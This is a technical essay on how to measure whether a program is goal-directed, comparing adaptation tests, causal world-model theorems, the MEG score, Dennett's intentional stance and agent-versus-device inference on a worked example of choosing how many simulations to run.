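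A program could instead run the backward induction itself, taking the payoff, the cost and the reliability as inputs and working out the best policy whenever one of them changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent in this way, as a map that gives a policy for every possible change to the environment, and calls the agent robustly capable if each of those policies is optimal. In its example, someone interferes with a wind measurement, and a robustly capable agent that has to answer a question about the wind ignores the report of "no wind" and relies on its prior probability and the remaining measurements. Similarly, if this program is told that its simulations are coin tosses, it stops computing and chooses using its prior.

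The solver adapts immediately, without retraining, so it has a much better claim to be an agent in itself. (This ignores the solver's own computation, which would not be negligible for larger problems.) But it adapts only to changes that its inputs can express and that someone enters. A solver whose code contains the formula max(b, 1 − b) as the reward for stopping has no input for the link between act and outcome, so if someone removes that link, it will still recommend two or three computations. A solver that calculates each option's expected utility from a model of outcomes will find that the options are now equally good and recommend no computations.

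Both solvers give the same policy for every cost and every reliability, as long as the beliefs are calibrated. To set the reward for stopping, one stores the formula's value for each belief, and the other recalculates that value from the consequences of acting. The adaptation test can distinguish the two solvers, even though the author of their code and their users might not have thought of them as having different goals.

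### A policy that tracks its own reliability

A third kind of program doesn't need to be told about the change, because its belief state includes the reliability of its own computations. Suppose it assigns probability p to its simulations being 80% reliable and 1 − p to their being no better than coin tosses. If it considers one problem at a time, it should run no computations when p is below 1/6, one when p is between 1/6 and 5/7, and two or three when p is higher.

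The program now solves a series of problems and learns the value of W after each one. By Bayes' rule, each right result multiplies the odds that the simulations are reliable by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong result multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose p starts at 0.9 and the simulations have become no better than coin tosses. After three right and three wrong results, p is 0.70, and the program cuts back to one computation per problem. After nine of each, p is 0.14, and it stops computing.

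If someone repairs the simulations later, this program won't detect the repair, because it no longer runs any. A program that planned over the whole series would run an occasional simulation as a test. That simulation might not help enough with the current problem to justify running it, but it could help with later ones, as with the second computation in the original example. The program would also need feedback about W to detect some changes. If the results became unrelated to W but still agreed with one another as often as before, comparing them wouldn't reveal the change.

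*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a general version of this, in which a planner holds a joint belief about the current state and which change has occurred. It proves that, over a finite number of steps, the value of optimal planning is still a convex function of that belief. Good's theorem therefore extends to evidence about reliability, so free information about whether the simulations work can't lower the program's expected value.

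Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a successful agent of this kind must keep some such record. Their agent must act in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same observable state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. This holds even if the agent doesn't use Bayes' rule or have a variable for the environment. In the series of problems, the start of a new problem looks the same whether or not the simulations work, but the best next step is to compute if they work and stop if they don't. Any program that reliably chooses correctly must have stored something about how earlier simulations turned out.

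No program can act optimally on the first problem both when the simulations work and when they are worthless. It has no record yet to distinguish the two cases, so it has to do the same thing in both. Computing loses at least 0.05 if the simulations are worthless, and stopping at once loses 0.28 if they work.

One might object that this program is also a fixed table, only a larger one, because it assigns a next step to every combination of belief and p, and that assignment never changes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a policy is adaptive if we count any change in its output as adaptation, and fixed if we note that it always gives the same output for the same input. The paper argues that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, and that the same is true of where an agent's boundary lies and whether it has a goal.

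Kenton and colleagues partly answer this question when they discuss an algorithm for bandit problems. The algorithm's code never changes, but its choices in later rounds depend on what happened in earlier ones. If "the policy" means how the algorithm plays a single round once it has settled down, that policy responds to a change in the payouts. The program that tracks its reliability passes the test in the same sense, but the short table does not, because no amount of experience would change how it handles a problem. So the two programs do differ under this description, although the observer chooses which description to use.

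MacDermott and colleagues measure how fast, how well and how widely a system adapts, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. They use Daniel Dennett's classification of agents, which distinguishes adapting by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. The short table adapts only when someone replaces it, the record-keeping program adapts by experience after a dozen or so results, and the solver adapts by planning as soon as it has the new numbers. The record-keeping program also adapts to fewer changes than the solver does. For example, it would keep computing if its picks stopped mattering, unless it also recorded payoffs.

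### What an adaptive system has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a system can't adapt well to a wide enough range of changes without having learned how its environment works. Once the system learns what has changed, it must choose a good policy without retraining. If its policies are optimal for every change in a large set, an observer can work out the causal diagram and all its probabilities from those policies, at least for the variables that affect the utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the loss in utility when that loss is small.

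The proof finds the point at which the best decision switches. In the three-computation example, suppose an experimenter replaces the simulations with coin tosses in a fraction q of problems and gives the solver the value of q. The first computation then adds (r − 0.5) × (1 − q) to the chance of a right pick, where r is the simulations' normal reliability. The solver stops recommending any computations when q reaches 5/6. At that point the gain must equal the computation's penalty of 0.05, so (r − 0.5) / 6 = 0.05. The experimenter can therefore infer that r is 0.8 without running a simulation or looking at the solver's code.

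A fixed policy reveals much less. If a program runs two computations and sometimes a third, an experimenter who knows the payoff and the cost can tell only that the reliability was between about 0.66 and 0.93 when someone worked out the policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for systems that face different goals in an unchanging environment. If a system can achieve many-step goals, an experimenter can use its choices to estimate the probabilities of what follows each action. For an event with a probability of 0.8, the estimate is within 0.06 if the system performs optimally on goals of up to 101 steps. Even for a system that achieves such goals only half as often as an optimal one would, the error is at most 0.08. If a system is optimal only for goals it must reach in one step, its choices put no useful limit on these probabilities.

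Richens and Everitt prove their theorem for *unmediated* tasks, in which the decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment. Reporting a value for W is unmediated, but choosing computations is mediated because the choice changes the results and the belief, which affect the reward. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to mediated tasks and to sequences of decisions with hidden states, so it covers the metalevel problem much better.

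The extension is limited because its reconstruction method assumes that the experimenter already knows the probabilities for the variables that the decision directly affects. Ceriscioli and Mohan list this among the method's assumptions in a workshop paper on the same result, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. In the example, those variables are the results of the computations, so the method would take their reliability as given and recover only the rest, such as how often W is 1. The calculation with q shows that one can sometimes recover the reliability too, but the general method doesn't guarantee it.

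The theorems also hold only for "almost all" environments, and the confidence reward in the example is one of the exceptions. Two simulations agree 68% of the time whichever value W has, so the best policy for confidence is the same however often W is 1, and nobody could work out that frequency from the policy. If the simulations were more reliable for one value of W, that frequency would affect how often they agree, and someone might be able to work it out from the policy.

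What a system must know to adapt therefore depends on its reward. A system rewarded for payoff must know how acts lead to outcomes, while one rewarded for confidence needs to know only how its results and beliefs behave, although this can include facts about the world that influence the results. Knowledge of the world is much weaker evidence of a goal about the world than the policy's response when acts stop affecting outcomes. For example, a solver rewarded for accuracy could have a perfect model of what every act would bring about and still keep computing exactly as before when its act lost all effect.

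## Scoring the behaviour with maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's choices by assuming that it pursues a proposed goal than by guessing at random. It requires neither a known reward nor a change to how the world works. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues developed MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), building on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

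### From a goal to a prediction

Predicting behaviour from a goal requires a model of what a system with that goal would do. The system might pursue the goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues build a family of model policies, one for each expected utility that some policy could achieve. Each model achieves its level and is otherwise as random as possible. This follows the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to choose the most random probability distribution that fits what one knows, so as to assume nothing more. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another justification, which is that this choice minimises the expected prediction loss in the worst case, where an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit.

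For a single decision, the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the model chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Backward induction gives the models for a sequence of decisions, and each step accounts for the randomness of later choices.

MEG compares every model with the policy's actual choices and keeps the one that predicts them best:

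MEG = max over models of E[ Σ ( ln p − ln(1/k) ) ],

where p is the probability the model gave to the option the policy chose, k is the number of options, and the sum runs over the decisions. The average is over the situations the policy actually meets. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat (one bit is 0.69 nats).

In their main example, a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Suppose getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best model has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese, matching the mouse. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly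 predictable, and its MEG is 0.69.

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG, because the set of models stays the same and only their β values change. MEG adapts an older method for inferring utility functions from behaviour. If that method is applied to a known utility function with β left at 1, rescaling the utility does change the result. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13, and doubling the utility would raise it to −0.018, although the mouse's behaviour is the same.

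MEG is never negative, since random guessing is always one of the models. It can't exceed the sum of ln k over the decisions, and it reaches this maximum when the policy is the only optimal one. It is zero for any utility function that the decisions can't affect, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the only model is random guessing.

Often nobody knows which utility function to propose. One can then choose a *target* (a variable or set of variables) and take the highest MEG over all utility functions that depend only on the target.

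MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes the player an extra square upwards. They took a good policy and made a fraction of its moves random. MEG for the game's own reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.2 with 50%. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function of position that best predicted the moves, and that score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. The two versions probably differ so much because the models rarely make disastrous mistakes, whereas a player who moves at random 10% of the time makes disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones.

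In another experiment they widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each width. MEG for the game's reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best utility function the network could find stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the real reward does. (With a one-square goal, the network's best function scored 34.3, less than the real reward. Its search can miss the best function, so its scores are only lower bounds.)

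### The example, one choice at a time

In the three-computation example, the decisions are the choices between computing and stopping. The pick follows from the final belief, so we don't need to count it as a decision. Any choices left after the program stops have no effect. The optimal policy always faces exactly three real choices, one for each computation it could run, so its MEG can't exceed 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08.

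For the hidden fact W, MEG is 0, because no computation changes W.

Now let the target be X, whether the pick is right, and ignore computing costs. X has only two values, so apart from scale there are three possible utility functions, which rank right picks higher, wrong picks higher, or both equally. The optimal policy is right 89.6% of the time, the most any policy can achieve. The best model therefore uses the first utility function with an infinite β. It always chooses the option that leads to more right picks, and if two options are equally good it chooses each half the time.

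| Situation | How often it occurs | Chance of a right pick after stopping | Chance after computing | What the program does | Probability the model gives this | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.896 | compute | 1 | 0.69 |
| One result | 1 | 0.8 | 0.896 | compute | 1 | 0.69 |
| Two results that disagree | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.8 | compute | 1 | 0.69 |
| Two results that agree | 0.68 | 0.941 | 0.941 | stop | 0.5 | 0 |

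Weighting each gain by how often the situation occurs gives 2.32 × ln 2 = 1.61. The 2.32 is the average number of computations the program runs, because a preference for right picks explains every computation but does not explain why the program stops after two results agree.

We can explain the stopping by adding the number of computations to the target. The policy is uniquely optimal for the utility function that gives 1 for a right pick and subtracts 0.05 for each computation. The best model predicts every choice with certainty, so MEG reaches its maximum of 2.08.

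The same is true if the confidence or accuracy reward replaces the payoff and the penalty for computing stays the same. With calibrated beliefs, the three rewards have the same expected value under every policy, so they produce the same models. MEG therefore can't distinguish between them, however well or badly the program chooses its computations.

### A goal about the final belief

The next target is the final belief alone, again without computing costs. The confidence reward max(b, 1 − b) gives the same values as the table, so its MEG is also 1.61. If any utility function of the final belief is allowed, one that equals max(b, 1 − b) up to 0.941 and stays flat above that has a higher MEG.

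With this utility function, stopping after two agreeing results is worth 0.941. A third result would raise the probability of the likelier answer to 0.985 with probability 0.765, which is still worth only 0.941, and lower it to 0.8 with probability 0.235. Computing a third result is therefore worth 0.908 on average, so the program should stop. The values for the other three situations don't change, so computing is still best in each. The policy is now the only optimal one, and MEG is 2.08.

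MEG is higher for the belief than for the outcome, but only because of a strange utility function. The function isn't convex, so it can't be the expected payoff of choosing the best available act.

If we allow only convex utility functions, the belief can at most match the outcome's score. By Good's theorem, a free computation then never lowers the expected utility, so the model stops after two agreeing results with probability at most 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It can gain at most 2.32 × ln 2 = 1.61 from the other situations. MEG also allows a negative β, so we must consider models that minimize a convex utility function. These do worse because they avoid the computations that the program runs. The only choice they could predict better than chance is stopping after two results agree, which would give at most 0.68 × ln 2 = 0.47.

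Other convex functions can score well below 1.61. A model that strictly maximized the entropy reward, 1 − H(b), would never stop after two agreeing results, but the program always does. The best model therefore maximizes this reward only approximately, with β at about 10, and its MEG is about 1.26.

### Why the belief can't score lower than the outcome

A theorem that MacDermott and colleagues call *pseudo-terminal goals* relates the score for the outcome to the score for beliefs. Suppose the decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, so that once those variables are known, the decisions give no further information about the target. Then MEG for the intermediate variables is at least as high as MEG for the target. As they put it, if a system is goal-directed towards next week and can influence next week only through tomorrow, it must also be goal-directed towards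 tomorrow.

The proof converts any utility function over the target into a utility function over the intermediate variables. The new function assigns each value of these variables the average utility of the target given that value. Both functions have the same expected utility under every policy, so they lead to the same models. Any prediction that follows from a goal about the target therefore also follows from a goal about the intermediate variables.

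In our example, the final belief is the natural intermediate variable between the computations and the outcome. But the causal diagram alone doesn't justify applying the theorem. W affects both the results and the outcome, so how the program arrived at its belief might reveal something about W that the belief doesn't. For example, a final belief of 0.8 can come from a single result or from three results that split two to one. If the program picked correctly more often after three such results than after one, the number of computations would help predict the outcome even when the final belief was known.

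With calibrated beliefs this can't happen. By Bayes' rule, both routes to 0.8 lead to a right pick 80% of the time. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves in general that the odds are the same as if the number of results had been fixed in advance. It also proves that, among all runs that end with odds of three to one for a hypothesis, the hypothesis is true three times as often as it is false, whatever the stopping rule. The models used for MEG make some choices at random, but this doesn't matter because their randomness is independent of W.

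The theorem's proof uses the diagram only to show that the probability of each outcome given the intermediate variables doesn't depend on the policy. Calibration guarantees the same thing here, so the proof still holds. For a utility function that gives 1 for a right pick, the proof gives a final belief b the utility max(b, 1 − b), which is the confidence reward. This explains why the two scores tie at 1.61 when only convex functions are allowed. The rest of the belief's score, 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47, comes from functions that don't correspond to any preference about the outcome.

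So a high score for beliefs is poor evidence that a program is directed toward its beliefs for their own sake. If its beliefs are calibrated and it picks whatever looks best, the beliefs would score at least as high as the outcome even if the program's designers had considered only the outcome.

### When the beliefs are wrong

Miscalibration doesn't always break the theorem. Suppose the simulations are 60% reliable but the program treats them as 80% reliable. When its final belief is 0.8, its pick is right only 60% of the time. This holds whether it saw one result or three that split two to one, so once the belief is known, the number of computations still adds no information about whether the pick is right. The proof requires a given belief to correspond to the same true chance of being right however the program reached it, which is a weaker condition than calibration.

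The order of the scores reverses if the program updates its belief equally after good and bad computations. Suppose it can run either an accurate simulation, which is 80% reliable, or a broken one, which is no better than a coin toss. Its belief moves to 0.8 either way. Training on payoff would teach it to run the accurate one, since its picks would then be right more often. A goal about the outcome predicts this choice perfectly, so its MEG is 0.69. A goal about the belief has a MEG of 0, because both simulations lead to the same final beliefs equally often. The program's choice is then evidence that something selected it for the outcome.

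Real miscalibration may be of this kind. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) simulated common statistical tests with priors chosen for convenience. The stated odds could match the true frequencies on average over the prior but not for particular values of the unknown quantities, and letting the results determine when to stop collecting data could make this worse.

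A mistaken program can also get a misleading score. Suppose a program designed for payoff works out its own policy, but doesn't know that its simulations are coin tosses. It runs two or three of them, expecting to be right more often. Every policy is right half the time, so MEG for the outcome is 0, while MEG for the final belief is still 2.08. An observer would conclude that the program cares only about its beliefs, when it is trying to get the right answer and failing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, citing a proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that differences between an agent's model of the world and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

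### What the score depends on

MEG depends heavily on the choice of target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target is its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The example has a similar problem. If the target is only the number of computations, a utility function that strongly favours two or three predicts the first two choices with certainty. This target doesn't include whether the results agree, so the best prediction for the third choice is a 0.68 probability of stopping, whatever the results. That adds 0.07, for a total of 1.45. A preference for running two or three computations therefore scores nearly as high as a preference for being right.

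| Target | Utility functions allowed | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | any | 0 |
| Number of computations | any | 1.45 |
| Outcome | any | 1.61 |
| Final belief | convex only | 1.61 |
| Final belief | any | 2.08 |
| Outcome and number of computations | any | 2.08 |

Adding variables to a target can never lower its score, because the larger set of utility functions includes all the earlier ones. An observer who kept adding variables would eventually give any deterministic policy the maximum score. A low score may mean only that the observer left out the variable that matters. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness.

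The score also depends on how often the program meets each situation. If the simulations were 60% reliable and the program kept the same policy, the first two results would disagree 48% of the time instead of 32%. MEG for the outcome would rise from 1.61 to 2.48 × ln 2 = 1.72, because the program would spend less time in the one situation where this goal doesn't explain its choice. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different situations.

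MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG in changed environments, which would combine it with the adaptation test. In our example, this would distinguish the goal of payoff from the goal of confidence. Suppose the environment is changed so that the act no longer affects the outcome, and the policy-chooser, who cares about payoff, responds by running no computations. A single utility function must then predict the behaviour in both environments. Payoff minus computing costs predicts it perfectly. No utility function that depends only on the final belief and the number of computations can do so, because the change doesn't alter how computing affects either of them.

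A policy that always does as badly as possible scores as high as one that always does as well as possible. In the example, a program that never computes is right half the time, less often than under any other policy, so a model in which it prefers wrong picks predicts with certainty that it will stop. Its MEG for the outcome is 0.69, the same as for the mouse that always finds the cheese. Most people would say that the program is lazy, not that it is trying to be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple remedy is to make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random choice, which would give this program −0.69.

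Observing a system's behaviour isn't enough to calculate its MEG. The models depend on what other policies would have achieved, so the observer must either run those policies in the same environment or have an accurate model of that environment. This is easy with three computations, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for large systems.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

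Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They know that MEG is zero in this case, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

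That reply is wrong about what zero means. MEG compares a prediction with random guessing, so a score of zero means that the proposed goal doesn't help predict anything. The hidden fact in our example is a case of missing cheese. No policy can score above zero for it, which is correct, because nobody could tell from the program's choices whether its goal was for W to be 1.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how one formalizes the problem, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But MEG is zero here too if the target is whether the mouse ends up in the hole. MEG is zero for targets that the decisions can't affect because all policies then have the same expected utility, even when the diagram contains an arrow from the choice to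 the target. The fourth row of the choice-by-choice table is a similar case. The chance of a right pick is 0.941 whether or not the program runs a third computation, so that choice adds nothing to the outcome's score. If the observer includes the mouse's path in the target, the score can rise, but it then measures goal-directedness toward a different goal.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. They ask how to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from one with a further condition added. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or only to have it. MEG can compare the two descriptions, but the shorter list never scores higher, because adding variables never lowers the score. In the example, the number of computations belongs in the target because each one actually reduces the payoff,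 but the score would have risen just as much if the program had stopped after two agreeing results merely out of habit.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The objection doesn't affect our example, because the simulations don't respond to the program. It would matter for a program like the bank predictor, whose reports influence people who may try to anticipate them.

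Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this, since they present MEG as relative to a set of variables. But once someone has fixed the policy, the environment and the target, anyone who calculates MEG for the outcome will get 1.61. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. That seems useful for safety, but it wouldn't show whether the program computes for the sake of its beliefs or its picks, because both lead to the same behaviour in the original example.

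### Later measures

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then finding an optimal policy for it. Their score for a policy is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. In practice, they train a classifier to predict which way a policy was produced, and if it assigns probability q to the second way, the score is q/(1 − q). They also try *sparse* reward functions, which are zero nearly everywhere, as a rough way of favouring simple goals.

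This method changes the ranking in the example if we restrict the random rewards to one target at a time, which Xu and Rivera don't do. The program can be in four situations with two options in each, so there are 16 possible policies, and picking one at random gives the optimal policy with probability 1/16. A random reward for the outcome favours correct picks half the time. When it does, it determines every choice in the optimal policy except the tie after two agreeing results, which is broken the way the policy requires half the time. The probability of getting the policy this way is therefore 1/4, and dividing by 1/16 gives a score of 4.

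A random reward that depends on the program's final certainty assigns separate values to certainties of 0.5, 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985. The policy is optimal if 0.8 is worth more than 0.5, 0.941 is worth more than 0.8, and 0.985 isn't worth enough to justify risking a fall from 0.941 to 0.8. If the values are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens with probability 0.135, so the score is about 2.2. The outcome now scores higher than the belief. MEG uses the best utility function for each target, which favours targets with many possible functions, whereas Xu and Rivera's score averages over all of them. For a reward based only on the number of computations, the score is 0, because no such reward (ties aside) would make the program stop when results agree and continue when they disagree.

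I would not put much weight on the exact figures, which depend on how one draws the random rewards.

 The ranking is more robust than the numbers, since it comes from the extra freedom that a reward for beliefs has.

Xu and Rivera tested their classifier on policies for 10,000 small random environments. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed put in some state, which policies optimized for a reward did less often. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a language model, which could distinguish versions trained on every word from versions trained on one or ten random words per text. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a system's goal may not be recognizable from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not tell which task a network was trained on. This is weak evidence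 against Xu and Rivera because their classifier for language models used activity, not weights.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate goal-directedness from ability. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the system's average return, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the best return possible with the system's abilities. A system that makes full use of limited abilities scores 1, and one that does worse than random scores below 0.

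In the three-computation example, choosing at random between computing and stopping is worth 0.618 after costs, and the optimal policy, which scores 1, is worth 0.78. The myopic policy is worth 0.75. It scores 0.81 if we assume the program could have looked further ahead, and 1 if we assume it could look only one step ahead. The program that never computes scores −0.73, so this measure distinguishes doing badly from doing well. But like MEG, it can't distinguish between the three rewards when beliefs are calibrated.

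Their experiments resemble the example. A language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block's height as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. To find out how well each model could measure, they also asked it to estimate the height of a single block. All eight models, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most of them built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

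Everitt and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to use their abilities fully, but they acknowledge that training may have taught the models to keep their outputs short. If so, a model might be trading accuracy against an unstated cost, as the optimal metalevel policy does. Under a score based only on the tower, a sensible decision to stop measuring would count as a lack of goal-directedness. The same problem arose when the target was the outcome alone, and the remedy is again to include the cost.

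Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural scores with an examination of a model's internal activity, partly because failure at a task can reflect lack of ability instead of lack of a goal. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids that it could see in full. It had no need to gather information, so their behavioural results don't bear directly on the choice of computations, but one result shows how ties can reveal a goal. In some grids, two routes to the exit were equally short, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. A preference for reaching the exit quickly can't explain this, but an attraction to objects that look like goals seems to. Similarly, explaining why the program always stops after two results agree requires the penalty for computing as well as a preference for right picks.

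## Which beliefs and desires the policy supports

Dennett's *intentional stance* explains behaviour by beliefs and desires together, and different pairs can explain the same behaviour. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. MEG scores only the desire, as a proposed goal, and assumes that the program knows how its environment works.

### What the stance adds to the bare rule

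Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* describes two opposed views of belief. In the first view, whether a person has a particular belief is a plain internal fact, like whether the person has caught a virus. In the second, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether the person has style or talent. Dennett accepts part of each, arguing that beliefs are objective but that we can find them only by adopting a certain method of prediction and seeing how well it works.

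The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises Dennett's three ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. With the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers intended. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is simply "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy".

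In the three-computation example, the program stops when one answer is two results ahead or when it has three results. An observer who says "it wants to know W" would expect three simulations every time, because a third result always changes the program's belief. As with MEG, "it wants to pick correctly" does better but doesn't explain why the program stops. The whole policy follows only if the observer adds that a correct pick is worth as much as 20 computations. The stopping rule gives the same predictions with no calculation, so the stance has no predictive advantage here.

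The stance becomes useful when circumstances change. If each computation costs 0.10 instead of 0.05, an observer who knows what the program wants can work out that the best policy now runs only one. The rule gives no hint of this. (As in the adaptation test, the prediction fails if the program follows a stored table.)

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people from physics alone and who find people as simple as we find thermostats. Anyone who has the program's short table is in the same position. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that someone who doesn't take this stance would still miss patterns that are visible only in terms of beliefs and desires. Using a separate table for each combination of cost, payoff and reliability would likewise hide what the tables have in common.

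In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point about animals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and a physiological account is unlikely to show what these have in common. Saying that the animal desires food then gives us a kind of understanding, and some predictions, that we couldn't otherwise get. The stored table doesn't meet this standard, since one mechanical rule covers everything it does. A program that sometimes simulates, sometimes looks up an old result and sometimes asks a person would come closer to meeting it.

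Dennett's method needs some changes to fit a program that computes. As jbkjr explains, one starts by assuming that a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and lowers this standard where necessary. But a program that believed every consequence of the rules of chess would have no reason to search for a move. Dennett set aside the problem of limited inference in that essay. One way to lower the standard, based on the optimal metalevel policy, is to assume that the program can't tell what a calculation will show until it has run it, but judges perfectly whether the calculation is worth running.

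Attributing desires is also harder for programs than for people, because we can start from common human desires such as food, comfort and survival, but have no such list for programs. Even the content of "it wants to know W" comes from outside the policy. Dennett notes that a thermostat's "belief" that the room is too cold could equally be a belief about the water level in a tank if the device were connected to one. Similarly, the same policy table could serve a program that simulates tomorrow's weather or one that simulates a bank's finances. Dennett thinks such substitutions become harder as a system gains richer connections to the world, and the three-computation program has only one connection, its simulations.

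### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a *device* by its input-output map and an *agent* by the function it optimises. An observer has a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and gives each list half of the prior probability. Every item on a list assigns some probability to the behaviour the observer then sees. Let M_d be the weighted average of these probabilities for the devices and M_g the average for the agents. By Bayes' rule,

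P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on the list wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The devices reacted only to their last move and to what was in front of them. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, so even a slow route was good evidence that the object was aiming for it.

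The result depends on whether a system is simpler to describe as a device or by its goal. Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much simpler to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

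The three-computation example is more like the thermostat. Suppose the observer's list contains 16 devices, one for each possible table (two choices in each of four situations), and 16 agents with different goals, one of which fits. Suppose also that all 32 make mistakes at an unknown rate. The right table and the right goal then predict the same choices, so the odds stay even however long the observer watches.

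The odds also depend on how the observer models a device. In the grid experiment, Orseau and colleagues estimated a device's choices separately for each situation. If we do the same here, the observer has four error rates to learn for a device instead of one. An observer who knows nothing about how often a system follows a rule assigns a probability of 1/(T + 1) that it will follow the rule T times in a row. Suppose the observer watches 25 problems, in eight of which the first two results disagree. The probability under the device list is 1/(26 × 26 × 9 × 18), or about 1 in 110,000. The agent that fits has a single error rate, so the probability of its 75 correct choices is 1/76. Dividing by the 16 goals on the list gives 1 in 1,216. The odds are now 90 to 1 that the program is an agent, although its behaviour is the same as before. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since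 they present the result as a subjective probability.

In larger problems, the goal is far shorter than the table. Suppose a program must choose among ten options with unknown success rates and can run at most 20 simulations. Its belief state records how many successes and failures each option has had, and there are about 69 billion states in which it still has a choice. A table would need an entry for each of them. The goal (the chosen option's success rate minus a fixed penalty per simulation) takes one line to state, and describing how the simulations work takes another.

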